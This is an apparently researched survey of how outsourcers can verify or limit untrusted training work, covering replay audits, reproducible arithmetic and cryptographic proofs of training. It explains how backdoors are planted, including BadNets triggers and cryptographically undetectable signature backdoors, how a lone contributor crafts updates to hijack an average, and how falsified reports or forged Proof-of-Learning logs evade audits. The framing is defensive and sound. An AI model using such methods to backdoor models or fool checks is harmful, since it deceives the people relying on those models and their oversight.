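# Trusting training done by others: how to check or weight the work of untrusted contributors

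## What is delegated and how it can go wrong

Outsourced training means having other people's computers do some or all of the work of building a machine-learning model. Some organisations outsource because they lack computing power. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 16,000 high-end graphics processors for Meta's language model Llama 3 405B, and few organisations own anything close to that. Others outsource because the data cannot easily be moved, such as the messages people type on their phones. In both cases, the outsourcer receives a model, or a piece of one, without having watched its training. Anyone who returns training results to the outsourcer is called a contributor. How far the outsourcer should trust those results depends a good deal on what it delegated.

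### A training step, an update and an average

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its parameters, together with a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, break a step into four parts. In the forward pass the network processes a small batch of examples, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong its outputs are. The backward pass computes, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly; the full list of these slopes is the gradient. Then each parameter moves a little way against its slope. Last, the optimizer, which is the rule that sets the size of each move, refreshes the running records it keeps. In the simplest case the whole step comes to

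w ← w − ηg

where w stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the pace. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a mistake at step 500 can affect everything after it.

An update is a contributor's proposed change to the parameters. It can be a single gradient or the total change after many training steps on the contributor's own machine. When several contributors send updates, the outsourcer's server must combine them using a formula called an aggregation rule. The obvious rule is to take their average.

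The best-known version is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the participating devices, called clients. Each client runs ordinary training steps on its own data and returns the new parameters. The server averages these parameters, weighting each client by its share of the training examples. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their training changes one parameter by +2, +1 and +1 respectively. The server then changes that parameter by 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1.

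McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting points produced a bad network. When the two networks shared a starting point, their average did better on the full training set than either of them. Federated averaging therefore gives every client the same starting model in each round.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the outsourcer supplies the data and instructions, and a provider does all the training. Commercial fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a customer's examples, works like this. Often the customer doesn't receive the model's parameters. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that with proprietary models the customer can only send queries to the finished product. An outsourcer with enough money can give the same job to several providers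 and check whether their results agree.

This outsourcer chose the data and the starting model, so in principle it could repeat everything, but in practice it must first have specified the job exactly. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training, has the model's owner publish the initial model, the dataset and enough further detail to determine the order of the batches, the optimizer, the random numbers and the numerical settings. That suits a routine job better than research. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that scientists typically don't know the final procedure until they have tried some out, so its framework fixes a candidate procedure only after the exploring is over. Computing power is the other obstacle, since an outsourcer that delegated because it lacked enough can repeat at most parts of the job.

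In a split job, the outsourcer keeps charge of the model and divides the labour. It sends the current parameters to many providers, each provider computes an update on a share of the data, and the outsourcer's server combines the updates and starts another round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained this way over ordinary internet links on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors could join. Each participant took 30 training steps on its assigned data before sending a compressed update. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for the same kind of open training on mixed hardware, with the goal of using thousands of consumer devices.

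Here the outsourcer can see every contributor's update in every round, and because it holds the data, it could recompute any of them. Each update is a small share of the work, so checking one takes far less compute than repeating a whole training run. But an honest update need not match the recomputed one. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier open run in which participants could change their settings or process more data than the baseline script called for, and the system paid them according to how useful their updates were. Under those rules, a mismatch may just mean that a participant improved on the baseline.

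Federated learning looks similar from the server's side, except that the data stay with the clients. The server sees the updates and the shared model, and it can ask clients for extra information, as *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) assumes. But it cannot see the examples behind an update, so it cannot repeat the computation. It must even trust each client to report its number of examples, which sets the client's weight in the average.

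Some clients, such as small sensors, are too weak to train anything, so they in turn delegate their training to a gateway or a cloud service. Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 29 such systems, 10 of which hand over all of the client's training. They stress that a valid digital signature on an update shows who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that anyone did the training.

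### Three ways for the result to be bad

The most mundane failure is that a provider does less work than agreed. Jin and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and receives a model trained with one pass over 50,000, a sixth of the work. The model would pass rough checks but do worse on unusual inputs. A provider can also start from a smaller, cheaper model than the one in the contract, or skip training altogether and make up a result.

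The best evidence of how often providers do this comes from a neighbouring market, the resale of access to language models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test meant to identify the model behind them. On a set of medical questions, one Google model scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Such identity tests are probabilistic, and the resellers were running models rather than training them, so the audit isn't direct evidence about training fraud. It suggests, though, that some sellers will substitute a cheaper product when buyers can't easily tell, and buyers of training are in much the same position.

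In federated learning, a free rider is a client that wants the shared model without contributing to it. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) says such a client may send back the model it received, add a little noise to it first, or submit the difference between one round's shared model and the next. That difference resembles a real update because it is the combined result of everyone else's training. Training usually still converges when free riders take part, so the damage may be more to fairness and cost than to the model.

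A second kind of failure is work done wrongly, which lowers the model's accuracy. A contributor might flip the sign of its gradients, which pushes the model toward higher loss, or send an update a thousand times too large. The outsourcer can catch large errors like these by testing the model on examples it held back, but it may miss smaller ones.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a chosen trigger, and whoever plants it wants the model to pass the held-out test. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider an outsourcer who accepts a network if its accuracy on private held-out data reaches a target. Their malicious trainer added examples with a trigger and a false label to the training set. The resulting traffic-sign detector lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, but it reliably recognised triggers such as a yellow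 Post-it note and could report a stop sign carrying one as a speed-limit sign. When they retrained a backdoored network on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average. A held-out test of any size is therefore nearly worthless against backdoors unless it happens to include the trigger.

### Fault, laziness and sabotage

The same bad update can come from different kinds of people, or from an accident. The standard example of an accidental fault is silent data corruption, in which a processor computes a wrong number without reporting an error. Ma and colleagues cite six interruptions that Meta attributed to it during 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini model. They also obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud company's tests, and ran the same deterministic program on each of them and on a healthy machine.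 The largest error in the gradient was about 5% of the gradient's size. The training loss stayed similar, but the parameters drifted away from those on the healthy machine, and on some of the faulty machines later fine-tuning produced sudden spikes in the loss.

Faults that do lasting damage don't necessarily look serious when they happen. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits in two small language models during training. Faults in the part of the network that determines which words attend to which others barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of the run. An outsourcer who only watches the loss curve would miss these faults.

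A lazy contributor wants to save money and still collect the reward. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, also lists other motives for free riding, such as a lack of data or computing power. In the open run of 2025, Lidin and colleagues had to guard against participants who copied a neighbour's update before the deadline, or who registered several times and uploaded identical work. Such contributors respond to incentives, so they should stop if a check makes cheating cost more than it saves. They may also adapt, for instance by training honestly in the early rounds and free riding later.

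A saboteur wants the damage itself and may accept a loss to cause it. The clearest public case involves an insider at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In August 2024 the company dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with model training, as Rogelberg (2024) reported for *Fortune*. It disputed rumours of damage in the tens of millions of dollars and said that its commercial projects were unaffected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), and alleged that the intern acted out of discontent over how the company shared out resources. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and one case is little evidence of how common sabotage is among outside contractors.

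Motive matters when designing a check, because a saboteur, unlike a faulty chip, will study the check. But the server receives only numbers, so it usually can't distinguish a bad update caused by a fault from one caused by sabotage. Researchers therefore often plan for the worst and speak of Byzantine contributors, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way. Below, "dishonest" means the same thing and includes machines that are merely faulty. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) adopts the strongest version of this assumption, in which the dishonest contributors know the aggregation rule, see everyone else's updates and work together.

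### Why the average gives no protection

If four honest contributors propose changing a parameter by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a fifth proposes −20, the average change is −3.2. The four honest proposals average 1.0, so the fifth contributor has reversed the direction of the change and more than tripled its size.

The fifth contributor can do better than crude vandalism. The honest updates add up to 4.0, so to make the average equal any target U it sends 5U − 4.0. Sending −4.0 brings the average to exactly zero and stops progress on that parameter, with a far less conspicuous number than −20. Blanchard and colleagues prove the general result. If the server multiplies each update V_i by a fixed non-zero weight λ_i and adds the results, a lone dishonest contributor with weight λ_n can force the total to equal U by sending

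(U − the weighted sum of all the other updates) / λ_n

for every parameter at once. Adding honest contributors doesn't rescue the average. With a hundred of them sending 1.0, the saboteur needs about −423 to produce the same −3.2, and a bigger number costs nothing to type. The weights in federated averaging don't help either, since a small weight only calls for a larger lie.

Limiting the size of updates is an easy partial remedy, and both of the open training runs above rescaled updates so that no participant could dominate by sending a very large one. If the server rescales all five updates in the example to size 1, the average becomes 0.6, so training moves slowly but in the right direction. A dishonest contributor can still send an update of ordinary size that points in a harmful direction, and several can do so together. Researchers therefore developed robust aggregation rules, which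 evaluate updates by how well they agree with one another.

### Verifying a result or limiting its weight

An outsourcer can respond to these failures in two ways. It can verify results by repeating some of the work, requiring a proof or comparing several providers' answers, and reject those that fail. Or it can limit how much any one update can change the model, without knowing which updates are sound. Verification can in principle catch all three failures, including backdoors, if the job is specified tightly enough and the check covers the step where the cheating happened. Limiting influence works even where nobody can repeat the computation, but it lets some error through and never identifies the culprit for certain.

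Both answers depend on an assumption about who or what can be trusted. Arun and colleagues can guarantee a correct result when several providers do the same job and at least one of them is honest. If all of them cheat, the outsourcer accepts a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues need only one provider, but they have to trust the protected hardware that runs the checks. Aggregation rules need a larger share of the contributors to be honest. The rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of contributors and f the number of dishonest ones, so a group of five can include only one dishonest member. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that no rule of this kind can bound its error once half the contributors are dishonest. *VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) does not require an honest majority, but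 assumes that the attackers want to be paid.

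## Auditing one provider by repeating part of the work

An outsourcer that has hired only one provider has no second result to compare with the first. The cheapest thing it can do is test the returned model on examples that the provider has never seen. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the number of examples it needs. If the model's true accuracy is p, and its accuracy on n randomly drawn examples is p̂, then

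P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

where ε is the margin of error. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of a misleading test that the outsourcer will accept, gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence, that is ln 40 / 0.0008, or about 4,600 examples. A margin of one point takes four times as many. The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula, so the same 4,600 examples will do for a tiny network or an enormous one.

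Such a test catches large drops in accuracy but can miss tampering aimed at a few inputs, as the BadNets traffic signs showed. *OVIG* reports an experiment in which a provider altered the training of an image classifier to change its answers on ten chosen examples. All ten answers changed, but accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. By Hoeffding's bound, measuring accuracy to within 0.08 points would take about 2.9 million examples, and the outsourcer would also need to know what accuracy honest training would have produced.

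### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings neither a test, however clever, nor a close look at the parameters can detect a backdoor. Their example is a bank that outsources the training of a model for approving loans. The provider plants a backdoor that approves any application once somebody changes a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and then sells this service to applicants. "Undetectable" here means that no algorithm that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

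Their first theorem covers an outsourcer who can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The provider adds a small program to the model that checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature of the rest. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on them. The provider holds the secret signing key, so it can adjust an input to contain a valid signature, and the program then overrides the model's answer. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored and clean models differ is infeasible. The construction works for any classifier, but it does not hide the signature checker from somebody who reads the parameters.

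The second theorem covers an outsourcer who has the parameters and the training data, but it holds only for special networks. The network in the main construction has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training sets only the output weights. The provider runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only by drawing the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction built into it. Adding that direction to any input flips the sign of every hidden unit and flips the answer. Telling the rigged distribution from the honest one is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

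*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) stresses that this setting is narrow. Other researchers have since extended the result to arbitrary networks, including language models, but they rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a version for deep networks that doesn't assume the outsourcer's computing power is limited. For the large models that people actually outsource, the second theorem is probably more a warning about what is possible than a practical method of attack. The first is more worrying in practice, because customers of proprietary fine-tuning services often have only query access.

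The outsourcer also can't count on cleaning up a suspect model. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a provider can rewrite any network as an equivalent one of similar size that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers disables a backdoor if the noise is larger than the input change that triggers it, but a provider who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to survive it.

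All this is good reason to examine the training instead of the model. A provider that must follow a fixed procedure on fixed data has few places to plant anything. The random numbers are one of those places, so the outsourcer has to supply them, have the provider prove it drew them properly, or generate them jointly with several servers that are not all dishonest. The approach also assumes that the provider contributes only computing power. If the outsourcer is paying for expertise, there may be no fixed procedure to check against.

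### The order of an audit

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing the fine-tuning of language models. The audit starts before training, when the outsourcer and the provider fix the specification: the exact version of the base model, the dataset and all the settings. They record these as commitments. A commitment here is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

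During training, the provider writes a record for every step. The record contains fingerprints of the training state before and after the step, a fingerprint of the batch of examples, and the reported loss and size of the update. It also contains the fingerprint of the previous record, so if an old record is altered, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. Every few steps the provider also saves a checkpoint. The checkpoint needs to include the weights, the optimizer's internal state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place in the dataset. These all affect the steps that follow, so a replay that lacks any of them can drift away from an honest run.

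After the last step, the provider arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, where each node is the fingerprint of the nodes below it, and publishes the top fingerprint. The provider can't then alter the record without the change being detectable, and it can show that any entry belongs to the record by revealing a short path through the tree. The auditor, who may be the outsourcer or somebody acting for it, picks random steps only after the top fingerprint is published. For each step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, runs the training forward to that step, and compares every state and reported number with the record. The auditor rejects the work if anything doesn't match or if the provider can't produce a checkpoint.

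The auditor has to draw the steps to replay after the provider has sealed its record, because a replay checks only whether each step follows from the state before it. If the provider knew that the auditor would replay steps 41 to 45, it could invent a plausible state for step 40, train honestly for five steps and make up the rest of the record. It could do the same if it could still edit the record after the draw.

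The provider must also have no influence over the draw. In the full ReplayAudit design, the auditor combines the record's fingerprint with a value that a public source of randomness publishes after the seal. The provider gets only one seal, because if it could prepare many, it could keep trying until it got a lucky draw. *SciCheck* applies the same principle after every pass through the data. The person training the model commits to the checkpoints, and something unpredictable, such as the next block of a blockchain, then determines the draw. They can then delete the checkpoints that weren't drawn, so they only need to store one pass's checkpoints plus the selected segments.

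Leaving even one fingerprint out of the commitments can let a provider cheat. When Xia and colleagues removed the fingerprint of the specification from an auxiliary checker, a provider could swap in a different base model unnoticed. Without the fingerprint of the batch, it could train on other data, and without the fingerprint of the checkpoint, it could forge the last block of steps. Even a complete audit doesn't check the specification itself, so if the agreed dataset contains poisoned examples, honest training on it will pass.

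### How many steps to replay

Suppose the record has N steps, k of them are bad, and the auditor draws s different steps at random. There are C(N, s) possible samples, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from N, and C(N − k, s) of them avoid every bad step. The chance of drawing at least one bad step is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

With 200 steps, ten draws and one bad step, the chance of drawing the bad step is 10/200, or 5%. An approximation makes it easier to calculate the sample size s that gives a 90% chance of drawing at least one of k bad steps among N. The sample misses each bad step with probability 1 − s/N, so it misses all k with probability of about (1 − s/N)^k. Setting this to 0.1 gives s ≈ N(1 − 0.1^(1/k)). For k = 5 and N = 200, that is 200 × (1 − 0.631), or about 74. The exact figures for N = 200 are as follows.

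| Bad steps (k) | Chance of drawing one with s = 10 | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |

These audits are good at catching providers that skip work. A provider that wants to save 5% of the cost by skipping steps has to skip about 5% of them, and checking 45 randomly chosen steps will then find a skipped one with 90% probability, however long the run is. A single altered step is much harder to find. A 90% chance of catching it requires checking 90% of the steps, which is 9,000 out of 10,000. In the image-classifier experiment above, the attacker tampered with 100 of 10,000 steps for each target, so checking about 230 steps would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. A more skilful saboteur might need to tamper with fewer steps, which would make detection harder.

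The formula understates the chance of catching a skipped update, because replaying from a checkpoint also covers the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. With five skipped updates, ten draws and a checkpoint every five steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that uniform sampling covers a skipped update 55% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the chosen steps alone. But a replay can detect a skipped update only if it includes that step. If the provider skips the update at step 51 and then trains honestly from the resulting state, a replay from step 60 to step 65 will find nothing wrong.

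A modest chance of detection can deter a provider who cares about money. Suppose the chance of detection is P, and cheating gains the provider G if undetected and costs it L if detected. Cheating then loses money on average when L/G is greater than (1 − P)/P. At a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain, and at 40.9%, only more than about 1.45 times. Deterrence therefore requires a contract or deposit that the outsourcer can enforce.

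### Letting the provider's numbers steer the draw

Uniform sampling ignores information that the provider has already handed over. ReplayAudit uses two reported numbers for each step: the change in the loss since the previous step, and the size of the parameter update. For each of them it computes

z = |value − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

which measures how unusual the value is for that run, and it adds the two scores. The 15% of steps with the highest totals form a high-anomaly group, and this group gets 80% of the draws. With 200 steps and ten draws, the auditor takes eight from the 30 most unusual steps and two from all the others that remain. The scores only decide where to look. The auditor never rejects a run without a failed replay.

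How well this works depends heavily on the kind of cheating. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 200 steps, five of them bad, three times for each of two violations. When the bad steps used four times the agreed learning rate, three of the five landed in the high-anomaly group in every run. Drawing ten steps to check then had a 64% chance of including a bad one, compared with 22.8% for ten steps drawn uniformly at random. When the bad steps skipped the update, only one of fifteen landed in the group across the three runs. In the two runs where the group contained no bad steps, the chance fell to about 5%, because eight of the ten draws came from that group.

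The time for a complete audit followed the same pattern in tests on a smaller model trained for 100 steps, with sample sizes chosen to give at least a 90% chance of drawing a bad step. For five wrong learning rates, steering cut the sample from 37 steps to 12 and the median time by 49%, from 265 seconds to 135. For ten, it cut the sample from 20 to 6 and the time by 67%. For five skipped updates that all looked normal, it raised the sample from 37 to 46, and the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. Time isn't proportional to the number of draws because each draw requires loading a checkpoint and replaying everything up to the chosen step, and the replays can overlap.

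The savings are somewhat overstated, because the experimenters knew which steps were bad when they chose the sample sizes, and a real auditor wouldn't. They also timed all these audits on a single honest run. All 29 audits of that run passed, which is reassuring about false alarms, and each of the three cheating runs failed under every sampling method they tried.

A deeper problem is that the provider supplies the numbers used to steer the audit. When the researchers replaced the reports at the bad steps with smooth, ordinary-looking values, the high-anomaly group contained none of those steps, and a 90% chance of detection took 92 draws, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. Replaying such a step would expose the false report, but the step was already bad, so the lie doesn't add to the steps the auditor could catch. Uniform sampling is therefore safer against a provider who knows the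 scoring rule. Steering seems best suited to catching mistakes and careless cheating.

The prototype also gives an idea of how long an audit takes compared with training. In a 100-step run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers planted a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update, then drew ten steps at random to check. The first seven passed. At the eighth, the provider had reported an update of size zero where the replay gave 0.085, and the audit stopped. Training had taken 363 seconds and this unfinished audit took 145, about 40% as long. With the same number of draws, auditing a longer run should take a smaller share of the training time.

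### Why an honest replay can disagree

An auditor can demand an exact match only if honest replays match exactly, and by default they often don't. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic. Adding 65504 and −65504 gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1. But if the machine adds −65504 and 1 first, it gets −65503, which has no exact 16-bit form and rounds back to −65504. Adding 65504 then gives 0.

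Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the pieces in different ways. In another example from Badash and colleagues, one short calculation gave 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. Such differences can grow over a training run.

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting it on different hardware as well. Besides the order of operations, differences between chips can prevent reproducibility. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same random seed can produce different random numbers on different processors.

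An auditor who can rent the same chips and software as the provider only needs the training to be deterministic. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on matching hardware, and every bit matched. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the whole system made the provider's training 13% to 50% slower, with the largest slowdown on long texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the deterministic routines, and writing the fingerprints and checkpoints added less than 1%.

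### Accepting small differences

Another option is to tolerate small differences between honest replays, as Proof-of-Learning does. Jia and colleagues introduced this method in 2021. As Arun and colleagues describe it, the provider logs checkpoints, and the verifier re-executes the segments in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues gave up cryptographic guarantees so that the method could handle large networks. They argued from experiments that faking a log for a stolen model would take as much work as training the model honestly.

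That argument failed the same year, when Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* how to produce valid logs with significantly less work than real training. They borrowed a technique for fooling image classifiers, in which an attacker adjusts an input until the network gives a chosen answer. Here the attacker adjusts a training example until one training step on it appears to produce a chosen model, and so builds a chain of intermediate models that never came from real training. An outsourcer that fixes the dataset in advance should be able to block this particular attack, since the adjusted examples wouldn't match that dataset.

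The problem goes beyond one trick. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), co-written by some of the method's original designers, concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness to adversaries as unsolved.

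The tolerance is a large part of the weakness, because a dishonest provider can use whatever difference the verifier allows for honest rounding. *OVIG* measured this with an attacker that pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the check allowed. The check, in the style of Proof-of-Learning, measured the distance between the provider's final weights and the replayed ones. On a small language model, the attack never succeeded when weights were compared after every step, succeeded 13% of the time when they were compared every 100 steps, and always succeeded when they were compared every 2,000 steps. On an image classifier, it succeeded 60% of the time even with a comparison after every step. *SciCheck* also compares weights, although it measures the discrepancy relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The *OVIG* results suggest that such segments should be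 short.

OVIG compares gradients. The auditors replay a segment to its end and compute the gradient twice on the same batch, once at their own final weights and once at the provider's. They check the full spread of differences across the parameters, since a single summary number can hide a large change in a few of them. The permitted spread is based on honest runs on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, with a safety factor of three. Some kinds of tampering show up more strongly in gradients than in weights, because the rules that turn a gradient into an update can shrink the difference.

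In the experiments, OVIG caught every instance of four shortcuts in the segments that the auditors replayed: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision and altering the inputs. These shortcuts typically produced differences hundreds to millions of times larger than permitted. The targeted attack changed 86% of the language model's chosen answers when unconstrained, but none when it had to stay within the limit. False alarms were rare, affecting at most 1.1% of segments when the limit came from one dataset and the training used another.

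OVIG assumes that most members of the committee replaying the segments are honest, and that whoever sets the limit is too. It models a million-step run in which a committee of five replays 5% of the segments, each 2,000 steps long, adding 14.3% to the total computation. Like any audit by sampling, this can miss tampering. If only one segment were tampered with, the committee would not replay it 95% of the time. OVIG therefore requires a deposit, about $493 in this example, that the provider forfeits if it fails the audit. Auditing only 1% of the segments would raise the necessary deposit to about $2,436.

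### Removing the differences

Requiring an exact match leaves a dishonest provider no tolerance to exploit, so several groups have tried to make training give identical results on different hardware. RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, does this by fixing the order of the additions within each sum. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum of products. RepOps lets the chip calculate different entries in parallel and in any order, but always adds up each entry's products in the same sequence.

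In 2025, Arun and colleagues found that RepOps slowed the training of a language model with a billion parameters by 67% on an A100 and by 374% on the older, smaller T4. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters took 126% longer. At the time, RepOps handled only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. A competing method calculates at higher precision and logs the rounding decisions so that an auditor can repeat them. It slowed training by 20% to 40%, but logged 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which would come to 18 terabytes over a million steps.

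The largest demonstration of RepOps that its makers have described so far is Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Donaghy and colleagues trained it for 29.5 days on 48 H100 processors. Besides fixing the arithmetic on each chip, they had to define the order of the training data independently of the number of machines and fix the order in which machines combined their gradients. As a result, anyone can replay a step of the whole cluster's training on one ordinary computer, whether it has an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or only a standard processor, and compare the result bit for bit.

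Training ran about five times slower than an optimised ordinary version on the full cluster, and 6.8 times slower on a single eight-GPU machine. Using 8-bit integer arithmetic kept it from being slower still, but left the loss somewhat higher than in a conventional run. The team published checkpoints every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step, so that many volunteers can each certify a few steps and together cover the run. Checking every step instead of a sample is a sensible response to a saboteur who needs only one bad step. It depends on volunteers taking part and on someone tracking which steps they have replayed.

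Hawkeye gives the extra work to the auditor. The provider trains at full speed on its usual hardware and only has to disclose which GPU it used, and the auditor imitates that GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues worked out the arithmetic by feeding the chips chosen numbers and checking which small terms remained in the result. They found, for instance, that the A100's generation adds the running total and eight products first, then adds the next eight, while the newer H100's generation adds all sixteen products at once. Their simulator matched the real chips on all 100,000 random small multiplications they tested.

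It is very slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices, and a single training step of a large model involves hundreds of matrix multiplications or more. It also doesn't yet reproduce whole models. For now it looks most useful for settling a dispute about one operation. Protocols such as Verde, covered below, are designed to narrow a dispute to a single operation.

The slowdown from making training exactly reproducible may be shrinking quickly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed for one set of fixed-order routines, and notes that the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, is deterministic from end to end. *CertiSum* (2026) goes further by computing exact sums for training in a 4-bit number format called MXFP4. Products of such short numbers need few digits,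 so a 32-bit running total can often hold their sum without rounding, and the order of addition then makes no difference. CertiSum checks whether rounding could occur and, if so, uses slower exact routines. Its training states agree bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA chips and across different ways of dividing the work, and it often runs faster than ordinary 16-bit training. An outsourcer whose job suits the 4-bit format could therefore audit on whatever hardware is cheapest, and the provider wouldn't have to accept a slowdown anywhere near Open-1B's.

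## Cryptographic proofs and protected hardware

Replaying part of a training run can miss a single bad step, and the auditor has to see the checkpoints and the data. A cryptographic proof of training avoids both problems. The provider does extra computation to produce a file, and by checking that file the outsourcer can be nearly certain that every step was right, without repeating any training. For large models, the extra computation is still enormous. Protected hardware requires far less, but the outsourcer has to trust the chip's maker.

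### What a proof of training establishes

Before training, the two parties fix commitments to the dataset and the starting model and agree on the algorithm. The proof then shows that running this algorithm on the committed data, from the committed starting model, yields the returned model. *ZKBoost* (2026), which constructs such proofs for a method based on decision trees, lists the usual requirements. Completeness means an honest provider can produce a valid proof. Soundness means anyone who produces a valid proof must hold data and a model for which the proven claim is true. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments.

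Zero knowledge adds secrecy to a proof but does not improve correctness. An outsourcer that supplied the data doesn't need them hidden from itself, but the provider may want to keep a proprietary base model secret or withhold the finished model until the outsourcer pays. Zero knowledge also allows later audits without revealing the model or data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which a provider first proves that its committed model came from its committed data. Auditors can later request any calculation on the model and data and receive a proof that the answer is right.

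As with replay, the agreed algorithm has to include the source of the random numbers. Otherwise, the provider could plant the random-weight backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues and still produce a valid proof.

### Proving one training step

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed how to prove that a step of LoRA was done correctly. LoRA is a popular kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains only small matrices added to it. Later papers call this system VeriLoRA.

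The provider first turns the computation into equations between whole numbers. It scales up each fraction and rounds it, so 0.25 might become 16,384 (0.25 × 65,536), and does all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Each entry of a matrix product equals a sum of products, which gives an equation. Functions such as exponentials have no simple equation, so the two parties agree on a table of correct input–output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. The equations cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the change to the trained matrices.

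Next, the provider commits to all the numbers involved, including every intermediate result. Unlike an ordinary file fingerprint, these commitments let the provider later reveal one value calculated from the committed numbers and prove it is correct, while keeping the rest hidden.

The central part of the proof is a method called sumcheck, which shortens a long sum until the outsourcer can check it directly. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The formula

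f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The exchange then goes as follows.

1. The provider adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 8 and 9, which add up to 17 as claimed.
2. The outsourcer picks a random x, say 10. The provider's formula gives 18 there, so the claim is now that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 18, a sum of two terms instead of four.
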